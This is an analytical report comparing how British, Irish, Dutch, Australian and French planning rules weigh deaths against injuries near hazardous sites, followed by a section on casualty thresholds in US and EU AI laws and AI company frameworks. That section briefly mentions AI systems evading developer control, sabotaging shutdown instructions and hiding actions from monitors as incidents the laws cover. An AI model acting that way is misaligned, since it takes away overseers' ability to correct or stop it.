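- Release A has 20 people inside the SLOD contour and 200 between the contours.
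- Release B has 100 people inside the SLOD contour and 120 between the contours.

With *w* for the weight of an injury, release A scores 20 + 200*w* and release B scores 100 + 120*w*.

| Weight of an injury | Release A | Release B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 101 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 112 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 160 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 220 | 220 | 1.0 |

A weight of 0 gives the number of deaths, and a weight of 1 gives the number of people who receive a dangerous dose or worse, which is what HSE's threshold counts. HSE considers an injury less bad than a death, and it can allow for this by tolerating a higher frequency of dangerous doses than of deaths. But a single allowance can't suit both release A, where one casualty in eleven dies, and release B, where nearly half do.

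The weight changes how much worse release B scores than A, but not their order, because the gap between the scores is 80 × (1 − *w*), which is positive for any weight below 1. The order can change only if the total number of casualties differs. A third release, C, might have 10 people inside the SLOD contour and 500 between the contours. It is the least serious of the three if only deaths count and the most serious by HSE's measure. At a weight of 0.1 it scores 60, between A and B. It overtakes A at a weight of about 0.03 and B at about 0.24.

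Whether an accident falls under a limit can also depend on the weight. HSE's limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people wouldn't apply to release A, which kills 20. If HSE restated the limit as 50 fatality equivalents, release A would reach it at a weight of 0.15.

### How good is the contour count?

HSE's method combines serious and minor injuries, so applying a weight of 0.1 to everyone between the contours overstates the harm. If only 60 of the 200 injuries in release A were serious and the other 140 had a weight of 0.005, the injuries would add 6.7 to the score instead of 20. The assessor can't tell from the two contours how many injuries are serious.

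HSE's shortcut can also get the number of deaths wrong. Suppose that the gas is chlorine, that people's sensitivity follows a probit through HSE's SLOT and SLOD loads, and that the number of people above a given load falls smoothly as the load rises. In release A, about 15 of the 20 people inside the SLOD contour would die, along with about 18 of the 200 between the contours and one person beyond the SLOT contour. That makes 34 deaths, compared with 20 by the shortcut.

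For release B, the same calculation gives 106 deaths, close to the shortcut's 100. The shortcut is less accurate for release A because ten times as many people are between the contours as inside the inner one, so even a low death rate among them adds many deaths. The population could be distributed this way if a plant had fields around it and a town farther out, which is roughly the layout that planning policy is meant to produce. At a weight of 0.1, the corrected scores are about 53 for A and 117 for B, so release B still looks much worse, but by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.8.

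### The Buncefield Board's objection

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board objected to the dangerous dose because of differences like the one between A and B. It thought the "or worse" part mattered more at sites with flammable materials, where the people affected are more likely to die than to suffer a lesser harm. The Board called HSE's choice "entirely sensible in its time" but said it had become a barrier to comparing sites, and noted that HSE was probably the only body using such a measure.

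Crossthwaite's model of the depot, for example, included Northgate, an office about 100 metres from the site boundary and the largest building nearby. He assumed it held 400 people by day, and calculated that the worst explosion would kill about 200 people. When he moved the building to 200 metres from the boundary in the model, an accident on that scale became less likely, but the worst case was still about 200 deaths. At 300 metres, the worst case fell to about 65.

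For Northgate's type of building, Crossthwaite put the chance of death at 49% above 350 mbar and 16% between 140 and 350 mbar. Among 400 people, that gives 198 and 64 deaths, close to his worst cases. So everyone in the office would probably still receive more than 140 mbar at 300 metres. If so, moving the building there would save about 135 lives in the worst explosion, but 400 people would receive a dangerous dose or worse in either place.

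The injury-weighted score would reflect the improvement. Crossthwaite assumed that half of the people seriously injured in such a building would die, so there would be about as many seriously injured survivors as deaths. At a weight of 0.1, the worst explosion would score about 220 with the building at its original distance and 72 at 300 metres. These scores are only a tenth higher than the deaths alone, so adding weighted injuries changes very little for explosions like this one, where injuries rise and fall with deaths. It matters more for toxic gas, because the ratio of injuries to deaths varies widely between releases.

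The Board, however, recommended that HSE adopt the individual risk of death everywhere, which amounts to giving injuries a weight of 0. It conceded in an annex that this measure leaves out serious injury. HSE's wish to count serious injury was one of its reasons for using the dangerous dose in 1989. This is still a fair argument against the Board's recommendation, though it doesn't answer the Board's objection. A weight of 0.1 would count serious injury and also meet that objection.

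The Board also argued that planners couldn't take societal risk into account while HSE used the dangerous dose, because HSE's limit for large accidents is expressed in deaths. This seems too strong for toxic gases, since HSE can estimate deaths from the SLOD contour whatever measure it uses to draw its zones. The argument is stronger for fires and explosions, where an assessor can learn little from the planning threshold about how many people would die.

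Counting only deaths is at least familiar. Crossthwaite points out that HSE used the risk of death to set distances around explosives stores, and that the British government used it for the safety zones at the ends of airport runways. Flanders, in Belgium, has also used it to plan around chemical sites, with a stricter limit for vulnerable people. Groups of five or more houses must be where the risk of death is no more than 1 cpm, while schools, hospitals and old people's homes must be where it is no more than 0.1 cpm.

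### Two maps of one depot

Crossthwaite's consultancy, DNV, produced maps that allow a direct comparison. One shows how often an explosion would exceed 140 mbar at each point around the depot. Another shows the yearly risk of death for someone who spends all their time in a typical brick house. Both have contours at 1,000, 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 cpm.

The Board's reading suggests that, at the outer edge, the contours for death extend farther from the depot than those for a dangerous dose. The 0.1 cpm contour for death reached about as far as the consultation distance that HSE had set after the explosion, while zones based on the 140 mbar contours would have led to a smaller distance. One would expect the death contours to be closer to the depot, because the risk of death can't exceed the risk of receiving a dose that might kill.

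The explanation is probably that HSE's threshold excludes the deaths in brick houses at pressures below 140 mbar. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. With his most pessimistic failure data, leaving aside the area where lorries fill up, an explosion happens once in 7,175 years, or 139 cpm. If every explosion produced the same pressure at a given house, the risks there would be:

| Pressure at the house | Risk of a dangerous dose or worse | Risk of death indoors |
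|---|---|---|
| over 350 mbar, inside the burning cloud | 139 cpm | 88 cpm |
| 150–350 mbar | 139 cpm | 45 cpm |
| 100–140 mbar | 0 | 10 cpm |
| 30–70 mbar | 0 | 1.7 cpm |

HSE's measure is the same in the top two rows, although the risk of death is twice as high in one of them. The more worrying error is in the lower rows, where the calculation leaves out a household with a 10 cpm risk of death. Real explosions vary in size, which would make these steps less sharp, and the industry curve behind the death rates may be too cautious.

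This is more an argument against 140 mbar than against thresholds in general. If HSE lowered the dangerous dose for people in brick houses to 50 mbar, at which about 1% of them would die, the calculation would include most of the missing deaths, but the top two rows would still look the same.

The contours also depend on factors other than the harm criterion. DNV ran the Dutch method for the same depot. It too measures the risk of death, but the Board says its contours were even smaller and well inside HSE's consultation distance. Different failure data had a still larger effect. In Crossthwaite's most optimistic case, which included measures to shorten a spill, the chance of an explosion fell from 139 cpm to 3.8 cpm.

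### Converting one risk into the other

If the risk of death were always, say, a third of the risk of a dangerous dose, it would hardly matter which one HSE used, because it could adjust its limits to match. Crossthwaite notes that HSE has published approximate conversions between the two. Franks, Harper and Bilo studied how they relate for toxic gases in *The relationship between risk of death and risk of dangerous dose for toxic substances* (1996), which HSE also cites for its method of finding SLOD loads.

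The ratio depends on how far the doses at a house tend to exceed the threshold. Suppose that each doubling of the toxic load divides the yearly chance of reaching it by 2ᵏ. If *k* is 1, a house that receives the SLOT load at 10 cpm receives twice that load at 5 cpm and four times that load at 2.5 cpm. If people's sensitivity follows a probit, the ratio works out as

risk of death ÷ risk of a dangerous dose or worse = exp(−*kμ* + *k*²*σ*²/2),

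where *μ* is the natural logarithm of the SLOD load divided by the SLOT load, and *σ* is *μ* ÷ 2.33. For chlorine, *μ* is 1.5 and *σ* is 0.64. A dangerous-dose risk of 10 cpm then corresponds to these risks of death:

- 5.0 cpm if *k* is 0.5, so that much larger doses are nearly as likely as one at the threshold;
- 2.7 cpm if *k* is 1;
- 1.1 cpm if *k* is 2, so that most doses only just cross the threshold.

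No single conversion factor works even for one gas, because *k* depends on the plant, the weather and the distance. The factor therefore probably varies across a single planning map. It also varies between substances, because the gap between the SLOT and SLOD loads differs. With *k* at 1, the same 10 cpm would mean a risk of death of about 8 cpm near an epichlorohydrin plant.

An assessor who knows both risks can calculate a weighted one without much extra work. Ignoring the few deaths below the threshold, and counting everyone who survives a dangerous dose as injured,

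weighted risk = (1 − *w*) × risk of death + *w* × risk of a dangerous dose or worse.

With chlorine at *k* = 1 and a weight of 0.1, this is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 10, or about 3.5 cpm. HSE could therefore weight injuries from toxic gases using contours and loads it already has. But the result would be no easier to compare with everyday dangers than HSE's present figure. The Board valued the risk of death partly because people can compare it with the chance of being struck by lightning, for which nobody publishes a weighted figure.

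### Why HSE might still refuse

The main reply is that the extra detail rests on poor data. Crossthwaite, who recommended giving serious consideration to the change to risk of death, explains why HSE's specialists had avoided that measure. Toxicology was one of the greatest uncertainties in the calculation, and they thought they could establish a dangerous dose more reliably than they could agree on the dose that kills half of a population, or on a full curve from dose to death. They also wanted to avoid the spurious accuracy that they saw in probits. They still examined predicted deaths in the background to check that their limits were reasonable.

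The choice of curve changes the estimated number of deaths in releases A and B. With the same spread of people and chlorine doses, the Withers and Lees curve gives about 10 deaths in release A and 58 in release B. A curve through HSE's two loads gives 34 and 106.

| | Release A | Release B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose or worse | 220 | 220 | 1.0 |
| Fatality equivalents, HSE's loads | 53 | 117 | 2.2 |
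| Fatality equivalents, Withers and Lees | 31 | 74 | 2.4 |

HSE's count stays at 220 whichever curve is used, which helps a regulator who may have to defend the figure at an inquiry. But the count is stable partly because it leaves out the difference in harm between the two releases, which matters most here. Release B is more than twice as bad as release A on both curves, although the curves give different totals for each release.

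So uncertain curves are a bigger problem for checking a release against a fixed limit than for ranking releases. An operator can still tell fairly reliably which of two releases to prevent first, but a council with a limit of, say, 50 fatality equivalents can't reliably tell whether release A exceeds it, because A is just over the limit on one curve and well under it on the other.

Injury forecasts are weaker still, because HSE publishes toxic loads for two death rates but none for lung damage, a week in hospital or lasting breathlessness. An assessor who also wanted to count people injured below the SLOT load would need a second set of toxic loads, from experiments that few people have done.

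The other objection is that many small injuries can add up to outweigh deaths. Flixborough killed 28 people and injured 89, while the chlorine release at Graniteville killed 9, put 71 more in hospital and sent at least 529 home after emergency treatment. If every injury counts as 0.1 of a death, Flixborough scores 37 and Graniteville scores 69, so the accident with about a third as many deaths looks nearly twice as bad. If each injury among the people sent home is weighted at 0.005 instead, Graniteville's score falls to about 19, roughly half of Flixborough's.

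The second ranking seems more sensible, but it came from splitting the injuries into two classes and giving one a small weight. Another equally careful assessor might have put some of the 529 in the higher class, especially since many people near Graniteville had abnormal breathing tests months later.

Rail companies can tolerate this problem because they use weighted totals largely to follow trends and decide where to spend money. If a measure prevents 200 slight injuries at the same cost as preventing one death, treating the two as equal may be a reasonable way to share out a budget. The problem is more serious for a limit on the harm a site may do to its neighbours, because if slight injuries have any weight, enough of them will outweigh any number of deaths. At a weight of 0.005, a release that gave 10,000 people sore eyes and killed nobody would reach 50 fatality equivalents, the same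 as an accident with 50 deaths. At 0.0005, it would take 100,000 people, which is still possible downwind of a large release in a city.

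## Do separate thresholds for injury and death work better?

Minor injuries such as sore eyes can outweigh deaths only if a regulator adds the two together. Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm avoids this. New South Wales does so, as does France in a different way. Ireland and the Netherlands set their numerical limits on the risk of death and leave injury mostly to other parts of the system.

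An invented case helps to compare them. A council is considering 20 houses, with 50 residents, near a store of a gas that scars the lungs at doses well below those that kill. Two accidents could reach the houses:

- A leak, at 40 cpm, would seriously injure a quarter of the residents and kill one in 1,000.
- A burst tank, at 0.5 cpm, would kill a fifth of them and seriously injure the rest.

A resident's yearly risk of serious injury is 40 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 10.4 cpm. The risk of death is 40 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.14 cpm, which is about 74 times lower.

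HSE would put the houses in its outer zone and not advise against them. Its toxicologists set the threshold at the dose that kills about 1% of the people exposed. The leak doesn't reach that dose, so HSE would count only the burst, at 0.5 cpm. The leak fits the written description of a dangerous dose fairly well, but the calculation uses the 1% figure, which works poorly for a gas that injures people at doses far below those that kill.

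### Ireland: the risk of death alone

HSA's proposed guidance of March 2026 draws its three contours where the risk of death is 10, 1 and 0.1 cpm. HSA calculates the risk for a resident who is always there, indoors for 90% of the time and outdoors for the rest, and then applies a matrix much like HSE's. Stricter rules apply to a new hazardous site, which may not expose any member of the public to a risk above 1 cpm, or anyone at a workplace outside its fence to a risk above 5 cpm.

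At 0.14 cpm, the invented houses are in the Irish outer zone, so the regulator wouldn't advise against them. If the leak were ten times as likely, the risk of serious injury would pass 100 cpm, but the risk of death would be only 0.5 cpm and the advice would stay the same.

The Irish test for large accidents doesn't count injuries either. HSA multiplies the frequency of each accident, in cpm, by the number of people it would kill, and adds the results to get the expectation value. If this is above 10,000, HSA always advises against the scheme. That figure comes from HSE's limit for a single accident that kills 50 people, which is once in 5,000 years, or 200 cpm, and 200 × 50 is 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000, the operator must show that it has done everything practicable to reduce the risk. For these houses, the leak and the burst together score about 7, which doesn't include the dozen or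 so people the leak would seriously injure.

A scheme must pass both the individual and the societal test, so passing one can't make up for failing the other. But both tests measure only death, so no combination of them will identify a site that mainly injures people.

Counting deaths does separate a dose that kills 1% from one that kills everybody, but the assessor needs a full curve from dose to death for every gas. For chlorine, HSA now proposes a newer Dutch equation instead of the Withers and Lees one:

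*Y* = −11.4535 + 1.93 ln(*c*¹·⁰⁴*t*).

Over half an hour, the new equation gives 1% deaths at 43 ppm and 50% deaths at 138 ppm, compared with HSE's 60 and 127. The older equation put 50% deaths at 250 ppm, so the new one nearly removes the disagreement with HSE at that level. The two still differ widely for short exposures. Over five minutes, the new equation gives 50% deaths at 772 ppm and HSE's load gives 311, because the Dutch specialists set the power *n* at 1.04 and HSE sets it at 2. HSE's specialists distrusted curves of this kind, and they would still have some reason to do so.

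### The Netherlands: a limit on death, and areas that need attention

The Dutch government also treats 1 cpm as the socially acceptable risk of death. According to the explanatory note to a draft decree, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), such a standard can be applied as a binding limit value or as a standard value, which the authority must take into account but may depart from if it gives reasons. Which kind applies depends on how vulnerable the people in a building are.

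The invented houses pass at 0.14 cpm. The note does mention injury, however. It describes the first aim of policy as keeping people from too high a risk of dying, and the broader aim as preventing and limiting injuries, deaths, damage and social disruption. Planners pursue the broader aim by laying out an area so that people there during an accident have enough protection against fire, explosion or toxic gas.

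"Attention areas" are the main tool for this. The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, introduced separate ones for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. Neuvel (2022), in *Externe veiligheid onder de Omgevingswet*, writes that they show where people indoors depend on additional protective measures. For some activities the area has a fixed size, and for others an assessor calculates it.

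Dutch attention areas show a council which kind of accident could reach a house. HSE's contours combine every accident at a site into one figure, so a council can't tell from them whether a house at 1 cpm needs stronger windows or a way to shut off the ventilation. For the 50 residents near the gas store, a ventilation switch might prevent many cases of lung scarring, even though the risk of death was never a reason to refuse the houses.

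The authority may not ask for the switch. An attention area doesn't forbid building, but it obliges the authority to consider group risk, which the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat defines as the chance that an accident kills groups of people. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), describes attention areas as replacing group risk, but under the draft decree authorities still have to weigh group risk inside them. So a house that meets the limit on death can still get permission inside a toxic-cloud area, and the authority is again required to weigh only deaths.

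The areas also depend on a model of how gas spreads and gets indoors, and the Dutch have already had to revise theirs. A government note published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2023), recommended a more accurate way to calculate toxic-cloud areas.

### New South Wales: a limit for each harm

New South Wales comes closest to a pure system of separate limits. In *Risk Criteria for Land Use Safety Planning* (2011), the New South Wales Department of Planning gives two reasons for not relying on deaths alone. Society is concerned about injury as well, and some people suffer harm at lower exposures than others, which a risk of death may not reflect. HSE had made much the same points in 1989, but the Australians kept the risk of death and added further limits beside it. For houses they are:

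| Harm | Highest yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Death | 1 cpm |
| Gas that would seriously injure sensitive people after a fairly short exposure | 10 cpm |
| Gas that would irritate sensitive people's eyes or throats or make them cough | 50 cpm |
| Heat of 4.7 kW/m² | 50 cpm |
| Blast of 70 mbar | 50 cpm |

The limit on the risk of death depends on how the land is used. It is 0.5 cpm for schools and hospitals, 5 for offices and shops, 10 for sports grounds and 50 for industrial sites. Other limits apply to heat and blast that could damage a neighbouring plant and set off another accident.

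The injury levels are well below HSE's dangerous dose. Heat of 4.7 kW/m² causes second-degree burns after 30 seconds. That dose is about 240 tdu, a quarter of HSE's figure. The blast level is half HSE's 140 mbar.

The houses in the invented example easily meet the limit on death, and would even meet the one for a school. But the chance of gas that would seriously injure people reaching them is 40.5 cpm, four times the limit on injury. New South Wales is the only one of these regimes where the risk from the leak exceeds a stated numerical limit.

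The consequences of exceeding a limit are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The New South Wales Department of Planning wants authorities to treat the figures as targets and to justify any substantial departure from them. Where a site exceeds one, they should consider carefully whether its economic or social benefits make the risk acceptable. According to the department's *Planning and assessment guidelines for hazardous industry* (2023), the authority deciding an application covered by the hazardous-development rules must consider the current guidelines, which include these criteria. So a developer whose site exceeded the injury limit would have to make the case for it, but could still win approval. This flexibility seems sensible when the forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of four, though a determined council could use it to justify exceeding any of the limits.

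A more basic weakness of the toxic limits is that they contain no concentrations. The New South Wales Department of Planning concluded from experience that no uniform criterion could cover all toxic effects, so it expects each assessor to search the available data and justify a level. This relies on the evidence that is scarcest. Two consultants could choose different levels for "seriously injurious" and reach opposite conclusions about the same leak. By contrast, every assessor uses the same HSE toxic loads, though these may be crude.

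The blast limit shows how uncertain the line between injury and death can be. The department's table gives a 10% chance of injury and no deaths at 70 mbar, but the industry curve for brick houses gives 1–3% deaths at that pressure. If the curve is right, someone in a house that received exactly 70 mbar at 50 cpm would have a 0.5 to 1.5 cpm risk of death, even though the limit is meant for injury. The separate limit on death would then provide some of the protection, which is an advantage of having both.

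### Limits without weights

The New South Wales Department of Planning does not add different harms together. It says that adding or comparing the risks of accidents that affect many people may need weighting factors, for example to compare the death of a child with that of an elderly person, and that these factors have no generally agreed values.

Its limits still imply a view about how bad an injury is. At a house, the limit for seriously injurious gas is ten times the limit for death, the same ratio as counting ten serious injuries as one death. The comparison is loose because the injury limit counts exposures that would injure sensitive people, and not everyone exposed would be injured. The two methods differ in how they treat a site with some of each harm.

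For simplicity, this example applies the injury limit to actual injuries. A site with a death risk of 0.9 cpm and an injury risk of 9 cpm narrowly passes both limits, while a site with no risk of death and an injury risk of 11 cpm fails. With an injury weight of 0.1, the first site scores 1.8 and the second scores 1.1, and a neighbour would surely prefer to live beside the second. Separate limits can therefore reject a site that is bad in one respect and still accept a worse one that falls just below both limits.

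This is a defect, but the same property keeps sore eyes from outweighing deaths, because no number of mild injuries can use up the allowance for deaths. A regulator could soften the defect by adding a rule for sites that come close to several limits at once, but writing that rule would require something like a weight.

### France: HSE's line with another on each side

France drew up its present system after an explosion at the AZF factory in Toulouse in September 2001. A 2003 law introduced technological risk plans. Under the *Décret du 7 septembre 2005* (2005), reproduced by Ineris, the national institute for industrial risks, the state draws up a plan for each listed high-hazard site. These plans can do more than British advice. According to IESF, a French engineers' association, they can restrict new building, require owners to strengthen existing buildings, and even lead to expropriation.

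The plans use thresholds from an order by the environment ministry, the Ministère de l'écologie et du développement durable's *Arrêté du 29/09/05 relatif à l'évaluation et à la prise en compte* (2005). For harm to people, the main ones are:

| | Irreversible effects | First deaths | Significant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas | set for each substance | 1% deaths | 5% deaths |
| Heat | 600 tdu | 1,000 tdu | 1,800 tdu |
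| Blast | 50 mbar | 140 mbar | 200 mbar |

The threshold in the column for first deaths is HSE's dangerous dose. France uses this threshold for all three hazards and adds a milder and a more severe one. The leak at the invented houses reaches the milder threshold, since scarred lungs are an irreversible effect. The more severe threshold separates a dose that just reaches HSE's threshold from one that is clearly worse, but it doesn't distinguish between doses that would kill 5% and 95% of people, because both are above it.

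As in Britain, the same French label can stand for different amounts of harm depending on the hazard. At 1,800 tdu, the usual British figure is 50% deaths and the Eisenberg probit gives about 24%, both far above the 5% that "significant deaths" means for gas. At 50 mbar, where the French table has irreversible effects, the industry curve already gives 1% deaths in a brick house. For flying fragments, the Ministère de l'écologie et du développement durable gives no threshold and asks the operator to analyse each case.

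France needs more data than Britain because its approach requires a dose for lasting injury for every gas. A guide from the Ministère de l'Ecologie et du Développement Durable (2004) pointed to two official collections of toxicity data and covered exposures of 1 to 60 minutes. Publishing levels nationally avoids the problem in Australia, where each consultant has to find their own, but it doesn't improve the underlying experiments.

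To judge how serious an accident is, an assessor estimates how many people outside the site would be in each of the three zones. For a toxic cloud, the assessor counts only people who might be in its path and may allow for shelter. Each of the three counts gives a severity class, and if the classes differ, the worst one applies. The assessor also puts the accident into one of five probability classes, choosing the worse one when in doubt.

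Taking the worst class still weights injuries against deaths, because somebody has to decide how many people in each zone make up a class. Suppose a class starts at 10 people in the zone for significant deaths, 100 in the zone for first deaths, or 1,000 in the zone for irreversible effects. One person in the worst zone then counts for as much as 100 in the mildest, which is equivalent to giving each person in the mildest zone a weight of 0.01. The difference is that the scale doesn't add the counts from the three zones, so an accident with 9, 90 and 900 people in them stays below the class.

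Some Swiss guidance covers an even wider range of damage. Kanton Luzern's *Massnahmenplanung Störfallvorsorge* lists the number of people killed and injured, the volume or area of polluted surface water, and how long a drinking water source is out of use. These measures can stay in their own units unless someone has to rank two accidents by severity, which would again require a rule for how much polluted water is as bad as a death.

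French planners can also exclude accidents in the rarest probability class under certain conditions, according to an extract from the guide to risk plans published by Ineris. If the burst tank met those conditions, the plan for the invented houses would depend on the leak alone. The map would then show a danger of lasting injury but no danger of death. That would be a fair description of daily life there, but it may not reassure people who remember Buncefield, because it leaves out the rare accident.

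### One set of houses, several answers

The table applies each rule to the 20 houses. The last two rows assume a limit of 1 cpm on weighted harm, which no regulator has set.

| Rule | Figure for the houses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, dangerous dose or worse | 0.5 cpm | HSE does not advise against them |
| Ireland, death | 0.14 cpm | the regulator does not advise against them |
| Netherlands, death | 0.14 cpm against a limit of 1 | pass, but the authority must consider group risk inside an attention area |
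| New South Wales, death | 0.14 cpm against a limit of 1 | pass |
| New South Wales, seriously injurious gas | 40.5 cpm against a limit of 10 | fail |
| France, leak only | above the line for irreversible effects | restrictions possible |
| Weighting, injury at 0.1 | 1.18 cpm | fail |
| Weighting, injury at 0.05 | 0.66 cpm | pass |

The leak affects the result only under the rules that measure injury directly. Those rules still involve a value judgement, whether they use weighting or a separate injury limit. Under weighting, the result depends on the weight. The Australian rule needs no weight, but its result depends on the limit of 10 cpm, and the houses would pass if New South Wales allowed seriously injurious gas as often as it allows irritating gas.

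A separate limit for injury is probably easier for councillors to discuss than a weighting. They are more likely to have an opinion on how often a leak should be allowed to put residents in hospital than on whether a scarred lung counts as a tenth or a twentieth of a death. They also can't see from a weighted total of 1.18 that the problem at this site is almost entirely injury.

### How far apart would the lines be?

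The choice of harm criterion alone can move a boundary a good deal. Suppose a long-lasting fire produces 8 kW/m² at 100 metres, and the heat falls with the square of the distance. Ireland's threshold for 1% deaths outdoors is almost exactly 8 kW/m², so its line is at 100 metres. The French line for first deaths, at 5 kW/m², is at 126 metres. The Australian injury line is at 130 metres, and the French line for irreversible effects is at 163 metres.

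The Irish and French lines both mark roughly where deaths begin, but the French line is a quarter farther out because it assumes people stay in the heat longer. HSA assumes one minute, while the French figures of 5 kW/m² and 1,000 tdu match only if the exposure lasts about two minutes.

Irish risk zones can be smaller or larger than British ones. For chlorine, if twice the load is half as likely, the risk of death is about 27% of the risk of a dangerous dose. HSE's contours at 10, 1 and 0.3 cpm are then equivalent to death risks of 2.7, 0.27 and 0.08 cpm. The Irish contours are at death risks of 10, 1 and 0.1 cpm, so all three Irish zones would be smaller. For epichlorohydrin, HSE's outer contour would be equivalent to a death risk of about 0.24 cpm, so the Irish outer zone would be larger.

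On DNV's maps of the Buncefield depot, the Dutch method gave smaller contours than DNV's own calculation, although both measured the risk of death. The methods must have used different sets of accidents, accident frequencies or blast models.

European law has not tried to remove such differences. Christou, Struckl and Biermann (2006), in *Land Use Planning Guidelines*, describe a shared EU database of accident scenarios and failure rates, but say it is not meant to make every country calculate the same distances. Some countries base their distances on how far a credible accident would reach, while others also consider its likelihood, and the guidelines accept both approaches. The guidelines warn that the available failure rates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. At the invented houses, an error of that size could put the leak at 4 cpm instead of 40, which would be well within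 the Australian injury limit.

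## How do AI laws and company frameworks count deaths and injuries?

Most American AI laws and bills that set a harm threshold count deaths and serious injuries together and put the threshold at more than 50 people in a single incident. California adopted this threshold in 2025 and New York in 2026, and the main bill in Congress uses the same number. European law sets the threshold at one victim. OpenAI has two thresholds that are far apart, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on what a model can do instead of a casualty count.

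### More than 50 people

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to over $1 billion in property damage.

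Only some kinds of incident qualify. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they include a model helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Harm from information that is already public doesn't count.

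The wording has some odd effects. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the threshold, but one that killed 50 and injured nobody would not. Ten unrelated incidents with 40 deaths each would also fall below it, because each incident is counted separately. HSE's calculation for a house, by contrast, adds up every accident at the site that could reach it.

An earlier version of SB 53 set a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act also started at 100, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both states now define catastrophic risk in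 the same way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York also relaxed its likelihood test. Its original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A "foreseeable and material" risk can presumably be much less likely, although neither state gives a figure.

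Summaries of these laws can easily leave out injuries. Davis Wright Tremaine's table lists California's threshold as "50+ deaths" and omits injuries. A reader of that table would wrongly conclude that the law doesn't cover an attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 300.

The definition mostly determines what developers must plan for and publish. According to CalMatters' *SB 53*, a large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

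Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which can involve far fewer than 50 casualties and sometimes only one. The law firm ZwillGen's guide, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes these incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. California allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die, while New York allows 72 hours.

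### The bills in Congress

A discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which circulated in the House of Representatives in June 2026, used the same pooled count of more than 50 people. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, with the same count and the same alternative of more than $1 billion in property damage, which excludes a fall in share prices. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it passes, it will stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers in this area.

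The FRONTIER Act's list of 22 definitions doesn't include "serious injury". This could matter, because one developer might count everyone who spends a night in hospital while another counts only people with permanent damage. Britain's rail companies had a similar problem when the legal injury classes changed, and they had to score each casualty under two sets of definitions.

The FRONTIER Act takes probability into account but does not set a figure for it. An independent organisation would assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks, given the probability and size of both. For a chlorine store, HSE's specialists estimate the danger and the council weighs it against the need for houses. The Act's assessors would have to both estimate the risks and weigh them against the benefits, which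 seems a lot to ask of people whose expertise is in AI safety.

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says that a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order. "Imminent" means only that the risk is present or impending, so the secretary would still have to decide how likely a disaster must be before issuing an order.

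Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. It does not count injuries, so an incident with nine deaths and 500 serious injuries would qualify only if the economic damage reached $100 million. The company would have 15 days to report, and the government could order measures up to shutting the system down.

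Lieu also covers events in which nobody is hurt, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down or hiding its actions from a monitor. This makes sense for a shutdown law, because it is best to shut a system down before anyone dies.

### Europe: one person is enough

Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" includes an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The term also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. As in California, death and serious harm to health are in the same category, but the Act sets no minimum number of victims.

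The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) then separates them. This is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. It sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model;
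- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

A death therefore has a shorter reporting deadline than an injury, however severe the injury. But a power cut that harms nobody has an even shorter deadline, so the deadlines make more sense as a guide to how urgently the authorities may need to act than as a ranking of severity.

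### What the companies count

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It still has safeguards against lesser harms.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. It gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as an example of a broader category of "severe harm". The example leaves out injuries, which California's law includes. This may be only loose drafting, but a literal reader could take OpenAI's threshold to be laxer than the law.

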